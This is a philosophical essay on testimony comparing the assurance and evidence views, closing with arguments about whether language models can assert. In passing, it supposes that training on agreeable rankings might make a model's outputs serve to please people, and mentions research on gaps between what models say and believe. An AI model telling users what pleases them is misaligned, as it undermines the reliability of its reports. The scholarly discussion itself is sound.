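In Grice's account of telling, the audience's reason for believing is meant to come partly from recognising that the speaker wants them to believe. *Getting Told and Being Believed* investigates how this recognition could be a reason to believe. As Faulkner reports Moran's point, another person's wanting us to do something doesn't generally give us a reason to do it. With evidence, the other person's wish seems to weaken our reason to believe. A detective who learns that someone put a footprint under the window to influence him will stop trusting it as a clue.

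This last point is too strong as a general rule. A doctor may order an X-ray purely to convince a stubborn patient that his arm is broken, and the X-ray is still just as good evidence. Unlike an X-ray, though, Grice's drawing is connected with Mr Y's conduct only through the person who drew it, so we need some explanation of why Mr X should be persuaded by it.

Moran's explanation, as Faulkner sets it out, keeps the intentions Grice attributes to the speaker and adds that she presents herself as accountable for the truth of what she says. This is meant to turn what would otherwise be only a wish, which the hearer could reasonably ignore, into an assurance.

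### Less than access to belief, and more

Moran says that, in one respect, sincerity gives the hearer less than access to the speaker's belief. A sincere speaker tells her hearer only what she takes herself to believe, whereas a soul in Plotinus's heaven would see what another soul actually believes. For example, a man with a repressed belief that he is a coward may sincerely say that he is brave, so anyone who wants to know what he really thinks of himself would do better to watch him.

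Being told something also gives the hearer more than he would get by merely detecting the speaker's belief. Because she is presenting the belief as she understands it, he can assume that it has survived her reflection and that she is ready to explain and defend it. If he had instead detected an unconscious belief, she couldn't say what supported it or what new evidence would change it, and he would have to assess it alone. Moran says that telling makes the speaker and hearer jointly responsible for the hearer's belief.

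He concedes that if people were typically mistaken about their own beliefs, sincerity might be worthless as a condition for accepting testimony. He adds that in such a world we would probably not have the practice of telling each other things.

The concession makes Moran's account depend on a fact about speakers that no analysis of speech can establish. A pharmacist might always be willing to justify what she says, yet have impressions of her own beliefs that are no better than chance. Her willingness might still be useful, since a patient could examine her reasons, but he would then be relying on those reasons, and her sincerity would add nothing. We can safely assume that people know what they believe about ordinary subjects, but whether language models know what they believe has to be tested by experiment.

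### Telling as an invitation to trust

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, argues similarly from how people react when others don't believe them. A woman tells a man who seems to need the time that it is noon, and he doesn't treat this as any reason to believe it. She will feel slighted, with some justification. If he had merely overheard her telling somebody else and disbelieved her, she would have no such complaint. Hinchman explains the difference by saying that she invited him to trust her and he declined the invitation.

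The man can doubt what she says without slighting her. If, for example, he saw her bang her watch against a lamp-post without noticing, he would mistrust the watch, and she would have no reason to be offended.

Hinchman's definition of telling resembles Grice's, but the speaker's aim is to give the hearer an entitlement to believe, rather than to produce a belief. The entitlement holds unless something defeats it, and she intends him to gain it simply by recognising that she is trying to give it to him. She hasn't told him anything unless he understands her. If he understands but won't trust her, she has told him but hasn't achieved the purpose of telling.

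The speaker takes a risk too. Someone who accepts her invitation and is then challenged can turn to her for a reason, and if she has none, he can complain that she misled him. Hinchman points out that people sometimes avoid this risk by asserting something in front of a person without telling it to him. A colleague might remark to nobody in particular that the last train leaves early on Sundays. If she is wrong, a man who overheard her and missed the train will find it harder to blame her than if she had told him directly.

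On this view, a hearer can acquire a right to believe something by recognising that the speaker intends him to have that right, much as a person accepts a gift by seeing what is offered and taking it. But a giver must already have what she gives, and a speaker who knows nothing about the matter seems to have no such right to pass on.

### The likeness to promising

Hinchman starts from J. L. Austin's 1946 comparison between promising something and saying that you know it. If someone has promised you something, you can rely on it and make promises of your own based on it. Similarly, Austin thought, if someone tells you that she knows something, you may say that you know it too, at second hand.

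Owens rejects the comparison because he thinks the speaker already answers for the belief she expresses. In *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Schmitt adds three differences between the two acts.

A promise needs acceptance. If I promise Elmer and Alma that I will weed the garden, and Elmer accepts while Alma shrugs, then only Elmer can complain if I don't do it. But if I assure them both that it rained in Portland, I have committed myself whether or not Alma accepts my assurance.

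A promise binds the promiser even if she made it irresponsibly, so the person who accepts it still has a good reason to rely on it. But an assurance that a speaker gives irresponsibly is not a good reason for belief, as Moran himself allows.

Finally, promises don't vary in strength the way assertions do. A lukewarm promise binds the speaker as firmly as an emphatic one, but "I think they're dangerous together" gives the patient less reason to believe it than "I'm certain they are".

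Moran can give up much of the comparison with promises. He needs only the claim that people can take on a responsibility towards someone by speaking, and apologies illustrate that. But Owens's challenge remains. If the patient read the pharmacist's opinion in a private notebook and came to harm because it was wrong, he could criticise her thinking, but he couldn't say "You told me". The assurance view explains why he couldn't. Owens can agree that speaking makes the pharmacist responsible for something more, as any action towards a customer would, and still deny that this further responsibility helps to justify the patient's belief.

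### The eavesdropper

Jennifer Lackey (2008) devised an example, which Schmitt quotes in full, to separate a speaker's assurance from a listener's reason to believe. Ben and Kate think they are alone in their office building, and Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with Irene, the new intern. Earl overhears them. Ben is right and has excellent grounds, and Earl knows as much as Kate about how reliable Ben is. Both come to believe in the affair because Ben said so. Ben gave his assurance only to Kate, yet Earl seems to have as good a reason as she does to believe him.

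Defenders of the assurance view have looked for something that Kate has and Earl lacks. Ross answers that Kate would challenge Ben's authority if she didn't believe him and could resent him if he proved untrustworthy. Hinchman adds that Ben could feel slighted by her disbelief, but not by Earl's. Lackey doubts that the two cases differ in these ways. Schmitt thinks they do, because Kate has accepted an offer that Ben never made to Earl, but he agrees with Lackey that this doesn't give Kate any better reason to think the story true.

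Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* discusses another difference between being told something and overhearing it. If a friend tells you that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library and someone challenges you about it, you can refer the challenger to your friend, which philosophers call passing the buck. Nickel cites some experimental evidence from Turri that people don't ordinarily give eavesdroppers this right. Nickel suspects that this has more to do with privacy than with knowledge, since an eavesdropper who demands reasons from the speaker must first admit to having listened.

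Moran's reply concedes less. He accepts that Earl gets a reason to believe without getting a right to complain, but says Earl gets that reason only because Ben was giving his word to somebody. If Earl had heard a voice through the wall saying "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain", he would have needed to know whether anyone was claiming anything before he could ask whether the speaker was reliable about Spanish weather. This seems right, and it protects Moran's view better than it protects Hinchman's, which ties the hearer's entitlement closely to the invitation. But it reduces the role of the assurance to showing everyone within earshot what kind of act the speaker is performing.

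*Retraction and Testimonial Justification* tries to separate the speaker's responsibility from the hearer's justification more cleanly, using cases where a speaker takes back what she said. A retraction cancels her responsibility, and she can retract without saying that her statement was false or explaining why. Suppose the pharmacist warns the patient, then sees her manager approaching and says, "Forget I said that." She no longer vouches for the warning. If the patient's justification consisted in her vouching for it, he would have lost that justification, yet he would still be foolish to take the medicines. A defender of the view might answer that he now relies on evidence, including the look she gave her manager. That answer is plausible here, but less so when the hearer has no evidence of why the speaker retracted.

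There may even be testimony that no one has ever vouched for. Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, describes a speaker so cautious that her speculations are more reliable than most people's assertions. When a hearer who knows this believes one of her speculations, Goldberg counts it as testimony, since the hearer relies on her authority for what she said. But the hearer relies on her authority because he has kept track of her record. In the stricter sense of testimony, on which a hearer can take the speaker's word without needing to infer, he therefore has only very good evidence.

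### Assurance from an unreliable speaker

A quack can guarantee a remedy as readily as a doctor can. Nickel regards this as a persistent problem for the assurance view, because a guarantee from someone who is lying, careless or incompetent doesn't improve the hearer's position.

On Schmitt's reading, Moran answers that a speaker who gives her assurance makes her words some kind of reason for belief, but whether they are a good reason depends on other conditions, such as her sincerity and the care she took in forming her belief. The quack has therefore given his patient a reason for belief, though a bad one.

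Schmitt replies that the first stage supplies no reason to think that a statement is true. If you accept my invitation to trust me, you have some reason to follow through, as you would if you had accepted an invitation to dinner. But a credible threat to hurt you for trusting me would override that reason, and no threat can weaken a reason for thinking that something is true. The speaker might offer to take responsibility for having been careful. But by the time she finishes her sentence, she either has been careful or hasn't, so she can only offer to bear the consequences if she wasn't. Someone who answered your question by flipping a coin could make the same offer, and it would give you no reason to believe the answer.

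Schmitt allows that people who expect to bear the consequences tend to take more care, and that someone willing to stake something on a claim is probably confident of it. These facts support belief, but only as evidence.

Faulkner thinks that the assurance view needs an account of trust. If the hearer must first believe that an assurance is genuine, he needs either evidence about this speaker or a general right to presume that people are honest, and either seems to make the assurance redundant. A hearer who trusts the speaker doesn't start from such a belief. He expects her to tell the truth partly because he is relying on her, and he presumes that she will. This explains why he would feel let down if he found out that she had guessed wildly, even if she had guessed right. But the quack's patient may trust in exactly the same way. Faulkner recognises this when he says that the hearer can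 be unable to tell the good case from the bad one. The cases differ in whether the speaker is honest and competent.

Nickel describes a case in which the assurance does seem to contribute something. Henrik wants to know whether some leftovers are still edible, and a brain-wave detector correctly informs him that Serena believes they are. He might still hesitate, perhaps because he has just had food poisoning and is stricter than she is about what counts as edible. If Serena *tells* him that they are fine, she can take his standards into account, and Nickel adopts Hinchman's proposal that this is part of what she takes responsibility for. Henrik can then learn something from her assurance that he couldn't learn from her belief. A pharmacist does the same as Serena when she thinks a drug combination is fine for most people but tells a patient with kidney disease to avoid it. Serena's assurance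 isn't enough by itself, because Henrik still needs her to be trustworthy, but it does bear on whether the leftovers are safe for him.

### What the speaker decides

Defenders of the direct-expression view also object, following Williams, that an honest speaker decides whether to speak but not what to say. They hold that choosing when to express a belief is no more giving one's word than choosing when to open one's eyes is seeing.

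Moran's account has an answer, which is that the speaker also determines what she is doing with her words. "They're dangerous together" could be an assertion, a guess, a line she is rehearsing for an examination, or part of a leaflet she is reading aloud. Her belief about the medicines is the same in every case, but the patient doesn't know what to make of her words until he knows which it is.

People do many things on purpose without deliberating, such as walking to work or shaking hands, and Moran agrees that speaking one's mind is the natural thing to do. The woman at the window can likewise give her word on purpose even though she simply looks out and answers, and if someone asked whether she had meant it, she would know.

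So both sides can accept much the same description of how honest people speak, but they disagree about which part of it makes the speaker answerable. The assurance view handles liars better, since the lying pharmacist gave the patient her word just as the honest one did. The direct-expression view explains more simply why a patient would want the pharmacist's word at all, which is that the pharmacist believes what she says and has good grounds for it.

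### What the assurance view asks of a speaker

On the assurance view, a speaker must be aware of what she is doing. Moran says that someone who gives her word must recognise the kind of reason she is offering and her own part in making it a reason. A man who says "The bridge is closed" in his sleep hasn't assured his wife of anything, even if he works for the highways department and would know. Evidence doesn't require this awareness, so the pharmacist's pallor is informative whether or not she knows about it.

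Putriningrum, in *The Importance of Sincerity*, argues that this requirement fits badly with Moran's view that sincere speech is spontaneous. A speaker who blurts something out may have no settled purpose and may not realise that she is making herself responsible for it. Putriningrum concludes that her sincerity gives a hearer only thin assurance, and that the hearer shouldn't rely on it alone. Moran concedes that people can take on responsibility in a shallow or confused way, and a man who impulsively offers to help a friend move house has still offered. But there must be a limit to how shallow or confused a speaker can be and still take on responsibility. Putriningrum discusses John McDowell's comparison of human speech with a bird's instinctive squawk on seeing a predator. Other birds are right to react to the squawk, even though the bird that made it hasn't given them its word.

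The speaker must also be free to withhold her word, either by declining to stand behind what she says or by offering it as a guess. Ross began from this freedom, arguing that because the pharmacist could have said something else, she couldn't treat her own sentence as evidence. If her employer makes her read the same warning to every customer, she can read it aloud without vouching for it, and a customer who wants her word has to ask, "But is it true?" Pressure doesn't always remove this freedom. A court can compel a witness to appear, but when he testifies, he is the one who swears to what he says.

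Unlike the direct-expression view, the assurance view does not require the speaker to hold the belief she states, so a self-deceived speaker or a liar still gives her word. But it does require a relation to the hearer that the direct-expression view does not need.

Finally, the speaker must be answerable for what she said. Her hearer must be able to ask her for an explanation and to complain if she misled him, and she must be able to respond by giving her reasons or taking the statement back. An unsigned note under the door that reads "Don't take those together" may have come from a careful and honest pharmacist, and the patient would be wise to heed it. But because it is unsigned, he doesn't know whom to ask about the danger or whom to blame if the note is wrong.

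## The view that all assertion is evidence

People seldom push warnings under doors without a reason, so even the unsigned note makes it more likely that the combination is dangerous. On the evidence view, the patient has the same kind of reason to believe the pharmacist when she warns him face to face, but a stronger one, because he knows more about her than about whoever wrote the note. David Hume gave the classic statement of this view in 1748. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that our confidence in witnesses comes only from observing that they are truthful and that facts usually match their reports.

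### Weighing a warning against what one can see

Maitra and Nolan (2008), in *Why Take Our Word For It?*, use an example against the assurance view. Two walkers, Dean and Irene, are at the foot of a hill. Their friend Betsy has assured them that a certain route is the best way up, but it looks unpromising from below. If Betsy's word is evidence, they can weigh it against the look of the hill by asking how often she is right about hills and how much anyone can see from the bottom. Defenders of the assurance view take her word to be a reason of some other kind, so they need to explain how to weigh the two. Maitra and Nolan claim only that the view's defenders haven't given this explanation, not that none is possible.

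In another example, Betsy tells Irene that a side road is a shortcut, Irene tells Dean, and they get lost. "Betsy told me" is a weak excuse, but "Betsy told me, and she has always given me good directions" is a much better one. Maitra and Nolan argue that if Betsy had taken on some responsibility for Irene's belief just by telling her, the first excuse should have worked at least in part. This is less convincing than the hill example, because Betsy could be to blame for misleading Irene and Irene for trusting her too easily.

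The evidence view also has an advantage over the idea that a hearer inherits the speaker's grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two detectives investigating the theft of a curry from a restaurant. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing them. But if you had inherited both sets of grounds, you would have strong evidence against both Steph and Seth, which hardly supports the conclusion that there was one thief. On the evidence view, your evidence is only that two good detectives agree.

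### What a hearer has to know already

To use an assertion as evidence, a hearer seems to need some reason to think its source is reliable. It isn't enough that the source happens to be reliable. Maitra and Nolan imagine someone who buys an old barometer at a garage sale and believes its reading without checking whether it works. Even if it works perfectly, the buyer doesn't come to know the air pressure.

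That requirement raises its own problem. To find out whether people generally tell the truth, I might check Alice's statements by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, but eventually I have to trust somebody I haven't checked. Some philosophers therefore ask only for reasons to trust this speaker on this subject. But a traveller in a strange city knows almost nothing about the man who directs her to her hotel, and a three-year-old hasn't checked her parents' record on anything. Thomas Reid, who opposed Hume on this question, argued that trust comes from nature rather than experience, because it is strongest in children, who have the least experience.

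Jennifer Lackey defends a compromise in which the hearer's reasons need only make it *not irrational* to rely on the speaker, but the speaker must in fact be reliable. This account probably covers the traveller. Whether it covers the child is less clear, though she is no easier to explain on the assurance view.

### From words to belief to fact

The evidence view comes in two forms. In the first, the pharmacist's words are evidence of what she believes, and her belief is evidence about the medicines. Graham reconstructs the hearer's reasoning this way. Simple probabilities show how much the patient's evidence can weaken over these two steps.

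Suppose a man asks a pharmacist whether two medicines are safe together, and he initially thinks it equally likely that they are or aren't. The probability that she believes they are safe is 0.9 if they are and 0.1 if they aren't. When she believes they are safe, she says so with probability 0.95. When she doesn't, she still says so with probability 0.2, perhaps because she is in a hurry.

There are two ways for her to end up saying "They're safe": she may believe it and say it, or say it without believing it. If the medicines are safe, the probability that she says so is

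0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875.

If they aren't safe, it is

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.275.

Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, write Bayes' theorem in a form that makes the next step easy. The probability of a hypothesis, given some evidence, is

1 / (1 + *bx*),

where *b* is the prior probability that the hypothesis is false divided by the prior probability that it is true, and *x* is the probability of getting the evidence if the hypothesis is false divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is true. Here *b* is 1 and *x* is 0.275/0.875, or about 0.31. So when the patient hears "They're safe", his probability should rise from 0.5 to about 0.76. If he could read her belief directly, *x* would be 0.1/0.9, and his probability would rise to 0.9.

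Now suppose she likes to please her customers, who want to hear that they can take both medicines. When she doesn't believe the medicines are safe, she still says they are with probability 0.8.

| What the patient learns | Probability of this if safe | Probability of this if not safe | His new probability that they are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| She believes they are safe | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| The first pharmacist says so | 0.875 | 0.275 | 0.76 |
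| The pleasing pharmacist says so | 0.935 | 0.815 | 0.53 |

The pleasing pharmacist knows as much about medicines as the first and reports a favourable opinion just as faithfully. She differs only in what she does when she lacks that opinion, but that makes her reassurance almost worthless. The patient would learn more if she did not say that the medicines were safe, since his probability that they are safe would then fall from 0.5 to 0.26. Researchers have looked for a similar gap between what language models say and what they believe.

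On this form of the view, words are a poor substitute for access to beliefs, as in the picture of Plotinus's silent souls that Moran rejects. No improvement in the pharmacist's honesty could take the patient above 0.9, because in this model her words depend on the medicines only through her belief. Even if she were perfectly sincere, he would be no better off than if he had read her mind.

The patient's prior opinion matters too. If he has read an alarming article and gives the medicines only a 0.2 chance of being safe, the first pharmacist's assertion raises that to about 0.44, so he should still think them more likely dangerous than safe. Jäger and Shackel argue on such grounds that a speaker can know something and tell it to a hearer who responds rationally but still isn't in a position to know it. They also argue that a hearer can come to know something that no speaker in the chain knew.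 The arithmetic makes this more plausible. If two pharmacists like the first one independently say that the medicines are safe, a patient who started at 0.5 should end at about 0.91, which is higher than he could get by reading either one's mind.

### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

In the second form of the view, the hearer can treat the speaker's words as evidence of the fact without considering what the speaker believes. In one absurd example, a pharmacist is wrong about medicines nine times out of ten and always says the opposite of what she thinks. When she says "They're safe", the probability that they are safe rises to 0.9. Although she is never sincere, her words are as good a guide as the first pharmacist's belief.

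Lackey's case of Stella, which Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*, is more realistic than the case of the pharmacist. Stella teaches fourth grade and is a devout creationist. She recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against creationism and says she believes it on faith. She also thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable library books, prepares her notes with care, and tells the class that modern *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her, and it seems that they now know this, although Stella doesn't believe it herself.

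Stella is insincere in the sense used here because she asserts something she doesn't take herself to believe, but she isn't trying to deceive the children about evolution. Lackey concludes that the children learn because her words are reliable, and that her own belief doesn't matter.

Stella's case is a problem for anyone who thinks that testimony transmits the speaker's knowledge, because Stella has none. Faulkner replies that someone earlier in the chain had it, such as the people who wrote her books. Carter and Nickel therefore design a case in which nobody did. Three religious physicists accept grants to look for a particle whose existence would count heavily against a tenet of their faith, expecting to show that it doesn't turn up. One of them observes it. The other two repeat the experiment, get the same result, and recommend the paper for publication. None of the three believes the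 result. Stella then teaches it to an elective physics class. It is hard to imagine three physicists confirming a result and still disbelieving it, but if this is possible, the class can apparently learn of the particle through a chain of people who all think it doesn't exist.

In another reply, Kletzl suggests that a lecturer like Stella is tacitly saying "According to the textbooks" at the start of every sentence, and she does know what the textbooks say. Robert Audi replies with a dilemma. If Stella would teach whatever the school required, true or not, then her word is too unsafe to give anyone knowledge. If the children know that the school requires only truths, they do gain knowledge, but not from her word alone. A defender of the evidence view can accept the second half of this dilemma, since on that view nobody ever learns from a speaker's word alone.

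The speaker's mind still matters in Stella's case. Her words are reliable because she has other beliefs, about what the evidence supports and about what teachers owe their pupils. If she lost either of them, her lessons might change. Jäger and Shackel also resist the conclusion, drawn from Lackey's cases, that the speaker's words matter and her mind doesn't. In ordinary life the two forms of the view probably apply together. *Testimonial Knowledge* points out that a speaker's assertion may be safe (it wouldn't easily be false) precisely because her belief is. The pharmacist's "dangerous" is reliable because she believes it and her belief is reliable. Stella's case shows that an assertion can become reliable in other ways.

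Ernest Sosa goes further, arguing that knowledge from a speaker is justified in a similar way to knowledge from an instrument, by the reliability of the source. A fuel gauge is worth believing if, given how it is built and installed, it wouldn't easily show a full tank when the tank is empty. A speaker is worth believing on a subject under much the same condition.

The obvious objection to Sosa's comparison is that a driver can't sensibly resent a fuel gauge, although he can resent a mechanic who tells him that the tank is full. The comparison can survive this, because it concerns why the driver is justified in believing that he has fuel, and his resentment comes later. But it also has to allow for people's ability to adjust what they say to suit their hearers, as the pleasing pharmacist does, an ability that would be a serious defect in a gauge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes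 that deception isn't essential to testimony either, since a reliable robot without freedom could in principle testify.

If Sosa is right, testimony is not a separate kind of reason from evidence. A language model's answer and a pharmacist's answer would both be evidence, and one would be better than the other only if it were more reliable on the question asked. A user would need some reason to think the model is reliable before trusting its answer, as they would with a barometer from a garage sale.

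### Putting a reputation at risk

Moran worries that deliberately produced evidence looks "doctored". Maitra and Nolan answer that an act can be good evidence *because* it is deliberate. For example, Irene wonders whether it will rain tomorrow and finds out that Dean has bet on rain. He will lose money if he is wrong, so he had a reason to look into it first. His bet is therefore some evidence of rain, and the more he has staked, the better the evidence. If someone had forced him to bet, or he had bet by accident, his bet would give her no evidence of rain.

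On the staking view, a speaker who chooses to say something stakes her reputation on it. Hearers remember who was right and who wasn't, so a speaker who wants people to believe her in future has a reason to be right now. Her choice to say something is therefore some evidence for it, in addition to anything else the hearer knows about her.

This view also answers an argument for the assurance view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. According to that argument, a fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that I was there whether or not I meant to leave it, but an assurance counts in favour of what I say only because I intended it to, so it can't be evidence. But when Dean bets on rain, he has to intend to bet for it to be a bet, and it is still evidence because he wants to keep his money.

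Maitra and Nolan use the idea to explain several things people do when they give their word. Saying "Take my word for it" raises the stake, because the speaker will lose more credit if she is wrong. An anonymous comment deserves less belief than a signed one, because its author is risking less. A friend usually risks more than a passer-by, because she will see you again. An eavesdropper like Earl can get the same evidence as the person addressed.

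The earlier figures can illustrate how a stake might strengthen the evidence. If the risk to her name lowers the probability that the first pharmacist says "They're safe" when she doesn't believe it from 0.2 to 0.05, her words raise the patient's confidence from 0.5 to 0.86. If she also checks a reference book before answering, and her belief is now right 95 times in 100, his confidence rises to just over 0.9. That is slightly higher than it would have been if he had read the belief she held before he asked. A defender of the staking view can therefore agree with Moran that being told something can be better than merely detecting what the speaker thinks, while explaining the improvement entirely as evidence.

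The view is hardest to defend for speakers who have little to lose. A stranger in Canberra who directs you to the Coombs Building will probably never see you again. Maitra and Nolan answer that people are creatures of habit and do better to be generally reliable than to recalculate each time, and that a hearer can use other evidence about strangers anyway. They also suggest that even a politician who has been right 25 times out of 25 may have something to lose from one mistake, because people may remember mistakes much better than successes. These answers are sensible, but they imply that in many ordinary cases the speaker's stake provides only part of the hearer's evidence. Maitra and Nolan accept this, since they never claim that it is the only evidence a hearer has.

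A harder problem is that a reputation for being right depends on what hearers can find out. A patient who takes two medicines and later falls ill may never discover that the combination caused it, and the pharmacist who reassured him may even gain a reputation for being helpful. A speaker's stake in being right is therefore weakest on questions that hearers can't check, which are often the ones they most need to ask.

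Maitra and Nolan begin their paper with a joke from the television comedy *Red Dwarf*, in which the robot Kryten offers to stake his reputation on a claim, is told he doesn't have one, and says he is hoping to acquire one. A language model can acquire a track record. But a speaker stakes its record only if it has an interest in being believed later and lets that interest guide what it says. If a model has no such interest, a user can still rely on its record, as she would with an instrument.

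### What Irene cannot ask of a bet

Defenders of the assurance view can accept that Dean's bet is evidence but deny that it resembles giving one's word. He might have placed it secretly and hoped that Irene would never hear of it. Maitra and Nolan themselves stress that she doesn't have to trust him to learn from it. If she takes an umbrella and the day is dry, Dean loses his money, but she has no complaint against him, because he never told her anything. He also wouldn't feel slighted if she saw the betting slip and still left her umbrella at home.

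Someone who is told a made-up forecast has a complaint against the speaker, and the speaker's loss of reputation doesn't settle it. A liar may work out in advance how a lie will damage his reputation and decide that it is worth it. He still owes something to the person he lied to after the damage is done. A speaker can also give her word with nothing at stake. A pharmacist who is emigrating tomorrow can give a patient her word as fully as one who will see him every month. The staking view implies that her word is weaker evidence, other things being equal, and perhaps it is, but it would be odd to conclude that she had promised him less care.

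Maitra and Nolan place responsibility for a belief entirely with the person who holds it. They can give the familiar reply that Irene's grievance, however just, doesn't make rain more likely. That seems correct, so the assurance theorist needs some connection between a speaker's being answerable for a claim and the claim's being right. The best candidate is the speaker's readiness to explain and defend the claim, which Moran finds in telling. If Dean has told Irene that it will rain, she can ask him which forecast he looked at, which she couldn't do with a betting slip. His answer may give her a better reason to believe him, or a reason to stop.

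## Whether a language model can perform the act of asserting

A user can question a language model in the same way. If she asks why two medicines are dangerous together, the model will normally give reasons, and if she objects, it may defend the warning or take it back. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, count this as one reason to take seriously the claim that chatbots assert things. They also point out that chatbots seem to use words for different purposes, such as asking, warning and making up stories. People who complain that a model "hallucinates" assume that it presented a falsehood as a fact, and they don't make this complaint about a short story they asked for.

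Bernard Williams was less willing to say that machines literally make assertions. In 1973 he remarked that if he used the word of a machine, he should put it in "heavy scare-quotes". He thought assertion was tied to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". More recent critics have proposed other requirements for assertion that a model might not meet.

### A function and a sanction

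Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it.

Outputs have a descriptive function, roughly, if they are supposed to be true or informative. If developers have only pretrained a model, its outputs are supposed to be probable continuations of a text. Asked about two medicines, it might give a false answer of a kind common on web forums and still be working as it should. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that such a model can't assert anything. But developers can train it further for "correctness" or "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to what its sources support). A false answer is then a failure by the standard of that training, so Butlin and Viebahn allow that a model trained this way may meet the function requirement. Not all further training would have this effect. If the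 people ranking a model's answers preferred agreeable ones, its outputs might acquire the function of pleasing people.

The sanction requirement comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Cappelen and Dever, lists several proposed norms, among them that one must assert only what is true, only what one has warrant for, or only what one knows. Butlin and Viebahn ask what makes any such norm apply to a speaker. Their answer is that other people can sanction her for breaking it, and as Williams and Bayne set it out, this involves three conditions:

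- the people she deals with keep track of how credible she is,
- she is sensitive to the fact that they do, and
- losing credibility is bad for her.

Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Some chatbots may be sensitive to these assessments, because developers use people's judgements of their answers to shape what they say. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for any current model. They suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings, though they don't give a full account. In their view, then, even a model whose training has given its outputs the right function can't make assertions.

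### Whether correction in training is a sanction

Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when it gives a wrong reading. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it adjusts in response, but it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it. By the same reasoning, correcting a model in training isn't a sanction, because the correction changes what the model will say without making anything go badly for it.

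Correction in training also differs from a sanction in who does it and what it affects. When a pharmacist misleads a patient who relied on her, the patient stops trusting her. The people who rank a model's answers usually haven't relied on them, and their rankings affect later answers, perhaps from a later version. *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* (Schlangen, 2025) considers the suggestion that a named model such as Claude suffers consequences when users abandon it or its developers retrain it, and replies that this gives some semblance of accountability, but "only in aggregate".

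The argument rests mainly on the condition that losing credibility must be bad for the speaker, and the thermometer example gives that condition less support than it seems to. Williams and Bayne point out that the thermometer not only lacks interests but also can't explain its readings, switch to telling a story, or understand what it displays. They think that if engineers gave it all these abilities, we would be less confident in denying that it was at least on the way to asserting. So the example doesn't show that its lack of interests is why we judge that it doesn't assert.

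A better test would compare two speakers who differ only in whether losing credibility is bad for them. The pharmacist who is emigrating tomorrow may have nothing to lose by being wrong, yet she still asserts that the medicines are dangerous. Butlin and Viebahn can reasonably answer that they require only that a speaker be *capable* of being sanctioned, and that she is, because a loss of credibility could damage her interests. But nearly every adult has such interests, so their condition is hard to test on people.

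The purpose of sanctions also matters. If they are meant to keep speakers accurate, correcting a model can serve that purpose without hurting the model. If they are also meant to let someone who was misled hold the speaker to account, correction doesn't achieve that. Butlin and Viebahn's case is more persuasive for this second purpose, but accountability to a particular person belongs more clearly to telling than to assertion in the broad sense of presenting something as true.

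### Almotahari on respect for the hearer

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also looks for what is missing in the speaker's relation to the hearer. The argument runs:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for her hearer.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that people do when assertion works as it should.
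5. Being able to do that requires being able to speak cooperatively.
6. So present language models can't assert anything.

Grice calls a speaker "cooperative" when she says what the shared purpose of a conversation requires, which usually means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Almotahari takes the idea of respect from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who defines it as a disposition to give something due weight in deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. A boxer can respect his opponent's left hook in this sense. A speaker has discursive respect when she gives due weight to what her hearer wants from the conversation. A pharmacist who lacks it might recite facts about both medicines without saying whether the patient can take them together.

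Almotahari defends the claim about language models indirectly. Almotahari argues that if two people are in a conversation that depends on cooperation and one respects the other's aims, the other ought to do the same, or he is taking advantage of her. You owe someone an explanation or an apology if you walk away while she is speaking, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot can't have had discursive respect for you, since you would then have owed it respect in return. Almotahari compares people who feel they should be polite to chatbots to players who feel uncomfortable about hurting a dog in a video game although they know it isn't real.

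The examples are convincing, but they don't show that the model lacks the disposition in the definition. You might owe it nothing because nothing you do can harm it. Almotahari suggests something close to this, that models aren't owed respect because nobody can make them "feel small". A model could be fully disposed to give weight to your aims, and closing the tab would still be harmless. Almotahari also accepts that an adult can have discursive respect for a very young child who owes none in return, because the child can't share the work of the conversation. A chatbot might be owed nothing for a different reason, that there is nobody to treat unfairly.

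Almotahari can reply that respect, in the sense that matters, includes the power to put others under an obligation. Present models probably do lack respect in this sense, but then it is harder to see why passing on knowledge requires it, or why a patient could learn about medicines in the normal way only from someone he could wrong. Almotahari says that if you found out a speaker didn't care about your aims, you would lose the justification her assertion might have given you, unless you had other evidence that she was reliable. This is true of an indifferent pharmacist, who may not have checked, but it isn't obviously true of a system that dependably answers the question you asked, even if nobody could hurt its feelings.

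Almotahari argues more directly that training teaches models to continue text plausibly without regard to truth, so they are at best like people who don't care whether what they say is true. But this describes pretraining. Butlin and Viebahn, who also deny that models assert, accept that further training may give a model's outputs the function of being correct.

The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because Almotahari reserves "assertion" for speech meant to pass on knowledge in a particularly direct way, by the speaker's giving her word. Small children who can't yet cooperate in Grice's sense don't assert in this technical sense, though Almotahari doesn't object to saying that they do in the ordinary one. In the terms used here, the argument is that models can't *tell* people things, which leaves open whether they can present something as true.

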